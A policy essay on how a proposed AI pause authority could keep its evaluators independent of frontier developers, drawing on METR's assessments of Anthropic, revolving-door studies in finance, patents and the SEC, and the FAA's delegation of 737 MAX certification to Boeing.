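| Hugging Face investigation, 26 August | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts | Redact non-public information | Some details removed; 30 raw reasoning quotations allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 test, 1 September | Ten business days with the model, and company data | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
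| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Research acceleration, 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

Anthropic's formal power was strongest over the October review, where it held a veto, but it redacted nothing. It redacted the most from the assessment for which it had shared the most. We would expect this pattern if a company redacts according to how sensitive the material is, and it means a contract alone is a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

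For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about 15 interviews. They also reviewed employee surveys and internal data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

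METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

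Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing the methods that sped up one company could increase it. But the same reasoning also applies to evidence that would support a halt, because the more a technique accelerates research, the stronger the case for both stopping and secrecy. Even a developer that applied the rule in good faith would therefore hide the most alarming findings.

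The rule also protects secrets from competitors, but a public authority doesn't compete with developers. Courts and regulators routinely handle trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality. METR did see the evidence, so the main restriction in November was on what it could publish. A pause authority with the same access could have acted on the evidence if it had the power to issue an order and could show a judge the confidential material in private.

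Anthropic's August risk report shows the value of reading the private version. The public version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2," and an official who read only that would have thought the question was closed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early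 warning threshold.

#### Who checks the evaluator?

Secrecy makes a captured evaluator harder to recognise. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators examine a company and publish only a general verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they did a good job. If they must publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the work, and a company gains less from choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. By this standard the Hugging Face investigation did fairly well, but readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

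Developers can also argue that every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March, and had probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. A pause authority holding every frontier developer's secrets would attract more capable attackers than METR does. That is a reason to fund its security properly, or to keep the most sensitive files on the developers' premises and inspect them there.

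### Government testers need permission too

Government evaluators also began with access that depended on developers' permission. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to provide major new models for testing before and after their release. No law required the companies to open their training runs or incident logs, and Congress still hadn't passed one by early December 2026.

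The British government founded its own institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023 without legal power to demand access to models, so testing depended on the companies' decisions. At that year's Bletchley Park summit, leading developers endorsed testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Cooperation then improved, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

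A government can put pressure on developers in ways that METR can't. The export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models in June gave every developer a reason to cooperate with official testers, whatever their agreements said. But this pressure depends on politics. An administration that wanted good relations with developers could stop applying it without changing any rules, and testers would again need the developers' permission.

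### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to the arrangement and cited the precedent of supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. By November, he had made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation.

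Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

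Continuous access would remove some of the restrictions on the OpenAI investigation. A team already in the building doesn't have to wait for an invitation after an accident, and it is harder to confine its attention to 18 days in summer. It can compare what managers tell the public with what engineers tell each other. It may also notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about, which a visitor with seven agreed questions would probably miss.

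Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it can't assess Anthropic's internal research without Anthropic's permission. Evaluators depend operationally on a developer that chooses them and can end their access, even if they have no financial conflict of interest. Embedded evaluators also can't stop a training run and can at most tell someone who has that power.

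### The record of the bank examiners

Bank examiners have much stronger access rights. US law lets federal examiners inspect a bank's books and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't refuse the visit. If needing permission for access were the only problem, examiners who worked inside the largest banks should have been hard to capture.

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why the bank's supervisors had failed to prevent the excesses that led to the financial crisis. Beim's confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described a culture in which employees feared speaking up and the search for consensus weakened warnings. Several interviewees thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in finding problems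 and following up on them. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the prevailing view, even if some might be disruptive.

This testimony describes cultural capture among people who had the legal right to see everything they needed. But it came from one institution after a disaster, when employees had reasons to blame the culture around them, and it doesn't measure how much deference changed the decisions.

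The New York Fed later recruited specialists to work inside large banks. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. They dismissed her in May 2012. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from recordings she had secretly made of her colleagues. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for her performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit. Her case is disputed, but it suggests that the New York Fed found Beim's advice hard to follow, even though it had paid for it.

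#### Would rotation help?

A common remedy is to move examiners before they grow too close to a bank. American regulators generally limit how long an examiner can lead the supervision of one large bank, often to about five years. There is little direct evidence on how much this changes individual examiners' judgements. The best-known study, "Inconsistent Regulators" (2014) by the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, examines rotation between agencies. It uses the fixed schedule on which federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Each of these banks is rated by both sets of examiners under the same system, and it can't choose which will come next.

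Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for two explanations, differences in the agencies' resources and the states' greater concern for the local economy, but none for the explanation that examiners were seeking jobs in the industry. So a judgement can depend on whom the examiner works for, even when the bank and the rules stay the same. A pause authority could check for this by having two separately managed teams take turns examining each frontier developer. A persistent gap between their findings would mean that at least one team was wrong.

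Rotation would be harder in AI than in banking. A five-year interval is far too long when an evaluator can become familiar with a company in a few months and several generations of models appear in a year. Few people are qualified, and each move takes someone away from the systems they know. An evaluator rotated off Anthropic would naturally go to OpenAI or Google, the competitors from which Anthropic wants to keep its methods secret. Moving staff between evaluators and developers creates further conflicts of interest.

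### A legal right to look

A statute could give the authority access that developers couldn't withdraw. The SAFE AI Act would partly do this by placing government evaluators inside companies. Congress can also demand documents without a new law, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic for the full November assessment. A subpoena would cover only that set of findings and wouldn't give anyone continuing access to the next model.

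The Hugging Face investigation indicates what such a statute should contain. The authority would choose the dates and the questions. After an incident, developers would have to preserve logs and securely store any model involved so that investigators could run it. After hearing the company's objections, officials would decide which findings were too sensitive to publish, and a court could review their decision. These rights would let an evaluator write a harsh report without risking the next invitation.

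Compulsory access has drawbacks. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to Wijk and colleagues were forthcoming, and the company supplied more data when the investigators asked for it. Under a legal demand, lawyers might answer each question as narrowly as they could. A company that had to hand over every incident log might also decide to record fewer incidents, so a right to see records is of little use without a duty to keep them. Even inspectors with the right to read every file would need help understanding them, and could depend on the company's engineers to tell them which ones mattered.

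The statute could shift some of that burden by letting the authority assume the worst when a developer withholds or destroys evidence, as courts sometimes do in civil cases. Concealing a dangerous result would then make a halt more likely, so the developer would gain less by hiding it. The rule would need limits, because an authority that wanted an unwarranted pause could demand records that no company keeps and treat their absence as proof of danger.

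## Does it matter if its staff come from developers and return to them?

Most people who can evaluate a frontier model could also get a job building one, usually for far more money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports, from METR's own disclosures, that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with the company about a job. The evaluator may have done the work well, but a pause authority would constantly face the same conflict of interest.

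Staff movement between a regulator and the companies it regulates is called the revolving door. Economists have studied it in several industries and reached conflicting results, partly because it can affect a regulator's judgement in different ways.

### How a job can affect a judgement

An official who hopes to join a company may go easy on it, even without an explicit deal, by giving it the benefit of the doubt when a test result is ambiguous. In a pause authority, this would mainly block pauses for developers that were hiring. It could also lead to pauses that single out those developers' competitors. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2019), Ben Lourie found that in the year before stock analysts joined a company they covered, they were more optimistic about it than other analysts were, and more pessimistic about its competitors. An evaluator who wanted to work at Anthropic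 might likewise be too hard on OpenAI.

The hope of a job with a developer can also make officials tougher. If companies hire regulators for their skill, an evaluator can impress them by finding a dangerous capability that everyone else missed, which would make a warranted pause more likely. But officials might also favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them. They could then set elaborate conditions for resuming work, making a pause last longer than it should.

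Staff who come from developers can keep the outlook they learned there, even if they never mean to go back. Someone who has spent five years at a developer may assume, as colleagues there did, that a strange test result is probably a bug. That assumption would benefit every developer. Contact at work can reinforce it. An article in ProMarket describes how lawyers at the SEC constantly meet defence lawyers, who are hostile to shareholders' class actions, and hardly ever meet the lawyers who bring those suits. AI evaluators similarly talk to developers' engineers every day. However, some people leave a developer because its work alarms them, and they may bring the opposite bias.

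### Evidence of leniency

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners often leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the law firms that later hired some of them. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each speciality, so examiners couldn't have picked the strongest applications from firms they liked.

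The hope of a job explains this pattern better than honest admiration for a firm's work, though admiration could also lead an examiner to approve more of that work and later apply for a job there. To separate the two explanations, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that examiners might have hoped to join but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2–11% higher for other firms in the ZIP code where the examiner eventually worked. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the office did not. The bias towards future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents were also weaker, with 21–27% fewer citations in later patents. None of these results proves that anyone made an explicit deal.

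Credit rating agencies show a similar but smaller bias. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with benchmark ratings from other agencies. Analysts who moved to a company they rated had inflated its rating before they left, but hadn't inflated the ratings of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation. A small bias may do little harm on a scale with about twenty grades, but a pause threshold has only two sides, so the same bias could change the outcome whenever a result was close.

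Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated 24,406 complex securities between 2000 and 2009. More than a quarter of them later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities of this kind. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78% more likely to be hired by such a bank. Kempf also estimated that when analysts' chances of a banking job rose by one standard deviation, for instance because banks were recruiting more, their ratings became 38–44% more accurate. But when analysts were generous to a particular bank, that bank became more likely to hire them.

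### Evidence of toughness

The best-known evidence against the suspicion that the revolving door weakens enforcement comes from the SEC's lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of them left for private law firms. As a group, those who left differed little from the others, except that they won larger damages in cases where the SEC won any.

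The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. A move from the middle of the range to the top quarter on this measure went with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms seem to want lawyers who know how to win against the SEC. But deHaan and colleagues found some signs of leniency. Enforcement was weaker on a few measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, near senior officials, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

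The study also found, in a smaller dataset, that lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither systematically softer nor harsher than their colleagues. This is rare evidence on whether staff hired from industry share its outlook, and it is mildly reassuring. But lawyers are used to arguing for whichever side employs them, and engineers who have spent years building a system may find it harder to change sides.

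deHaan and colleagues could study only the cases that the SEC brought. It doesn't publish information about companies it investigated and never charged, so a lawyer who did a future employer the largest possible favour would not appear in the data. A pause authority would have the same blind spot, because a record of tough halts would reveal nothing about the halts that evaluators talked themselves out of recommending.

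Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Banks may need people who understand the rules at such times. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies appointed 10.3–28.9% more former regulators after the rules that applied to those companies tightened by one standard deviation. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their data on whole workforces can't rule out favours in individual decisions.

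### Why the findings differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because some studies measured how strict departing staff were overall and others measured how those staff treated a particular future employer.

| Study | Overall conduct of staff who left | Treatment of the future employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patents | About 7% more grants | More lenient still |
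| Cornaggia and colleagues, company ratings | No inflation for other companies | More lenient |
| Kempf, complex securities | More accurate | More lenient |
| deHaan and colleagues, SEC cases | Tougher, if they joined specialist firms | Not tested directly |
| Lucca and colleagues, bank regulators | More departures when enforcement was strict | Not tested |

All three studies that examined how officials treated their future employers found favouritism. An official can be skilled and generally strict yet still be generous to one company. It is therefore uncertain whether the evidence on the SEC clears its staff of favouritism. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on the agency inconclusive.

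It probably also matters how easily others can see an official's work. Law firms can see how a lawyer performs in an SEC case, so being tough helps the lawyer show skill. Most supervisors at the patent office approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny, which makes it safer for an examiner to favour a possible future employer. At Moody's, a separate team monitors and adjusts ratings after they are issued, so a careless analyst may be found out.

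Credit rating is the closest parallel to AI evaluation. In both, a few specialists make technical judgements about complicated products, and the companies that make or sell those products can hire them at much higher pay. Patent examiners and SEC lawyers usually leave for law firms, whereas an AI evaluator can go straight to the developer. Kempf's findings suggest that a pause authority's staff would probably be competent but biased towards one or two companies. The authority would have less protection against this bias than Moody's has, because a bad rating eventually shows up in losses, while a dangerous capability an evaluator overlooked might stay hidden until it caused a disaster.

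Even a bias of the size found among patent examiners could matter, because a single extra pass might allow a training run that should have been stopped. Suppose an authority reviewed 20 borderline results a year and, in the worst case, every reviewer hoped to join the developer in question. If they were as lenient as the patent examiners, about two extra results would pass each year.

### The market for AI evaluators

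The pay gap is much wider in AI than at the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann put an examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000. The main pay scale for American civil servants stops at about $200,000. At the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very large awards will have raised that average, but even a third of it would be more than twice the civil service maximum. A developer also loses little by offering a job as a favour, because it gets a skilled employee in return.

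In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) expect talent to be the scarcest resource for a new oversight body, because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Two of the three authors have held senior AI posts in the US government.

Government institutes have recruited from developers and lost staff to them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. The British institute hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind for senior technical posts. These moves show how small the field is, but they are not evidence that anyone favoured a former or future employer.

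Private evaluators draw on the same group. Bak-Coleman notes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report assessing OpenAI and other companies. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the published safety documentation for its GPT-4o model. He later helped write an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, another research organisation. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how Page Hedley moved from OpenAI to a university research centre, then to a charitable funder, and then to Guidelight, an evaluation group he co-founded.

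#### Marriages, friendships and shares

Ties to developers can also come through family. In September, Curi reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended, and the article gave no evidence that the marriage had affected the findings. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers.

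Rivals may object to such ties even if the ties do no harm. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), another Axios article from that week, reported that sceptics in the industry considered METR's personal and financial links with Anthropic unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, but that complaint is more about safety advocates than developers.

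An AI developer can own shares in the company that evaluates its competitor. In November 2026, OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns a stake, OpenAI has an embedded assessor partly owned by its closest rival, and a harsh finding would look suspicious even if it were correct.

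#### The case for hiring insiders

AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of frontier developers were well suited to evaluating models. This is a good argument for recruiting from developers, because a former employee may know which internal records to ask for and recognise an implausible excuse. That would make the authority less dependent on the company's own engineers. An authority that refused to hire such people might be independent, but developers could easily mislead it.

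The field is so small that strict rules are difficult to follow. METR's November assessment relied on so small a team that having to replace one evaluator could have been a serious loss. But the field's small size doesn't justify letting evaluators return to a company they have just judged, and it has even less to do with whether they may own shares in it.

The existing standard for private evaluators mostly doesn't address staff moving between evaluators and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, asks in the standard whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks about competing interests from the previous four years. METR did disclose the job talks,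 and the test in its own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would trust it less, at least on points that depended on that person's judgement.

A government authority would start with a stricter rule, because US conflict-of-interest law already requires federal officials to step aside from matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. A private Standards Authority would have to adopt such a rule itself. To limit the loss of expertise, it could follow the guideline panels of American heart specialists, which let members with a relevant financial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator with a conflict could then explain a test without voting on whether it justified a halt.

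### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts what former officials can do for some time after they leave. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he couldn't personally appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for a year. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, points out that he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes. A rule like this would do little in AI, because a developer that hired an evaluator would mainly want to know how the authority tested models, and the evaluator could explain that without contacting a former colleague.

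A ban on taking the job at all would be more effective. Federal law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. Kempf's results support a narrow ban of this kind, which would remove the reward for favouring one company but leave other careers open. A broad ban would also remove much of the incentive to do accurate work.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, however, so evaluators who rotated among all of them to avoid growing too close to any one would soon be banned from working anywhere in the frontier industry. Evaluators who stayed with one developer could still judge it too harshly in the hope of a job at a rival. The authority could limit the ban to companies an evaluator had judged in the past year and require evaluators to declare any job talks with other developers.

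At the salaries above, waiting a year before moving from a $200,000 government job to a $1.5 million one would cost a recruit $1.3 million. The authority could pay former staff during the wait, but a civil service salary would cover only a small part of the loss, and some people would decline to join. Amit Seru, one of the economists who studied the bank regulators, warned in an interview reported by PBS that locking the revolving door would be devastating for agencies that depend on a flow of talent. His data show that regulators have been leaving sooner. About 88% of people who started work in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. The best-educated tended to leave soonest.

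Tabakovic and Wollmann found the strongest evidence of favouritism, but they too caution that this evidence doesn't by itself justify restricting the jobs examiners can take later. They couldn't measure how many good examiners a ban would deter, or how much harder examiners work in the hope of a better job. For a pause authority, one biased decision could do far more damage than one bad patent, which makes a narrow ban easier to defend. But an authority with too few capable evaluators could make the same harmful decision through ignorance.

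### Bans on holding shares

The case for banning officials from holding shares in developers is stronger. Suppose a former developer employee joins the authority with $5 million of the company's stock. If a halt cut the share price by 10%, the official would lose $500,000, or two and a half years' pay at the civil service maximum. Unlike the loss of a possible future job, this loss would come as soon as the halt took effect. Owning shares also gives officials no reason to do better work, so a ban wouldn't remove the benefit that Kempf found in career ambitions.

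Federal conflict-of-interest law covers an official's own holdings and those of a spouse or minor child. A private authority would need an equivalent rule, and should extend it to stakes in competitors of the developer being evaluated, because an evaluator with shares in one developer could profit from halting another.

Banning staff from owning shares in developers makes hiring harder mainly at the start. Employees who leave a developer may forfeit shares they haven't fully earned, and may be unable to sell the rest until the company allows it or goes public. The government can reduce the cost by letting officials who must sell postpone the capital gains tax. The authority could also have new recruits oversee other developers until they have sold their shares. But a ban can't stop staff from hoping to own shares again after they leave the authority.

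### Higher pay

Better salaries would make a developer's offer less tempting and give evaluators more to lose if they were caught doing favours. They would also compensate recruits for giving up their shares and accepting limits on their next job. Raising salaries is the only measure that makes hiring easier, but it requires funding.

A hundred evaluators at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, ten times the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget but less than a fifth of the amount at stake in the example of a 30-day halt at Anthropic. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the expense, since Congress would have to pay evaluators more than twice the president's $400,000 salary. A body funded by developers could pay such salaries without asking Congress, but it would depend on the industry for its budget.

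Nguyen and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, in which the government pays for students' education in return for a period of service and then offers them stable careers. They want evaluation to become a profession with rules on conflicts of interest, so that people no longer use it as a step toward a job at a developer. This wouldn't produce experienced evaluators in time for an authority that opened in 2027, but over several years it could supply people who had never worked for a developer and didn't expect to.

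Those recruits would also help counter the outlook that former developer employees share with the industry, which neither a waiting period nor a ban on owning shares can change. An authority could pair the two groups on each evaluation and have both write down their conclusions before discussing them. If the former employees kept dismissing warnings that their colleagues took seriously, managers could see the pattern and investigate it.

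## What went wrong when the FAA delegated certification to Boeing?

An authority that can't hire enough evaluators may delegate some of the checking to a developer's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every American airliner design before airlines can use it, has relied on delegation for more than 50 years. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

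Few people outside the industry had heard of the arrangement until two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA." Democratic staff wrote the report, and according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee's Republicans called it "partisan," so its verdict needs checking against the other inquiries.

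### From individual engineers to a company unit

Previously, the FAA itself appointed private engineers to inspect and test on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it had fully introduced by 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorised companies, and experienced companies could choose and manage the employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, then called authorised representatives.

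Boeing had also paid the representatives under the old system. The important change was that Boeing managers now stood between them and the FAA, partly because the FAA wanted to field fewer individual inquiries. Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the FAA to clarify a technical method, but discouraged them from raising wider concerns. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives once knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

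The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, or about one engineer for every 60 authorised representatives.

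### How MCAS passed

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft harder to handle near a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

Boeing had promised customers an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA insisted on such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

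At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact." They agreed to keep using the name internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing later told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and as a new system, and the committee accepted that some communications did this. The FAA knew that MCAS existed but knew much less about what it could do.

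Boeing's safety case depended on pilots recognising and counteracting any mistaken activation of MCAS. FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds and immediately correct heavy forces on the controls. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome "catastrophic." Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, one of which gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time. One slow response doesn't show how most pilots would react, but it did show what could happen if the assumption failed. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

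Boeing had designed the software to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. This version could activate repeatedly using data from one sensor, whereas Boeing's version for a military tanker used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told committee staff that he hadn't known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second test.

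About three hours after managers approved the MCAS redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot did. FAA test pilots learned of it by taking part in the flight tests, but they didn't tell the colleagues responsible for training or for overseeing Boeing. Boeing also failed to update the relevant certification plans.

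The FAA still had a chance to notice, because it had kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other, which needed corrections, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both sides had followed the established process.

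### Pressure on the authorised representatives

In November 2016, at the height of certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to the FAA and their ordinary jobs as Boeing experts.

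When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey, he said that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. Understanding the process was not enough if nearly a third feared using it. Still, the survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how many representatives gave in to pressure. Only about a third of them responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

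The representatives' behaviour over MCAS suggests that colleagues could sway them without intimidation. In 2015 one asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger the software, and in 2016 another questioned its repeated activation. Colleagues reassured them, and neither took the matter to the FAA. Someone who works with the designers every day may find their explanation convincing, especially when reporting a concern to the regulator would delay a project everyone wants to finish. A developer's employees would be in the same position if an AI authority let them decide whether a model had crossed a pause threshold.

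### Capture or something else?

Boeing's failure to share information explains much of what happened, because FAA officials couldn't consider a simulator test they had never heard of. But some officials did know about the redesign, and Boeing's concealment doesn't explain why the FAA delegated two safety analyses to the company after deliberately keeping them for itself.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives more weight to staffing. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that limited resources may have left too few FAA experts on the project, some with little experience of its key technologies. They thought delegation could be safe with enough oversight, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight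 Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (February 2021) reported that the inspector general found the FAA still struggling with limited engineering resources after the crashes.

The House committee found that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. A shortage of engineers doesn't explain those decisions. In an internal survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff responded, so the survey may exaggerate the discontent, but the committee's findings about the overruled specialists don't depend on it.

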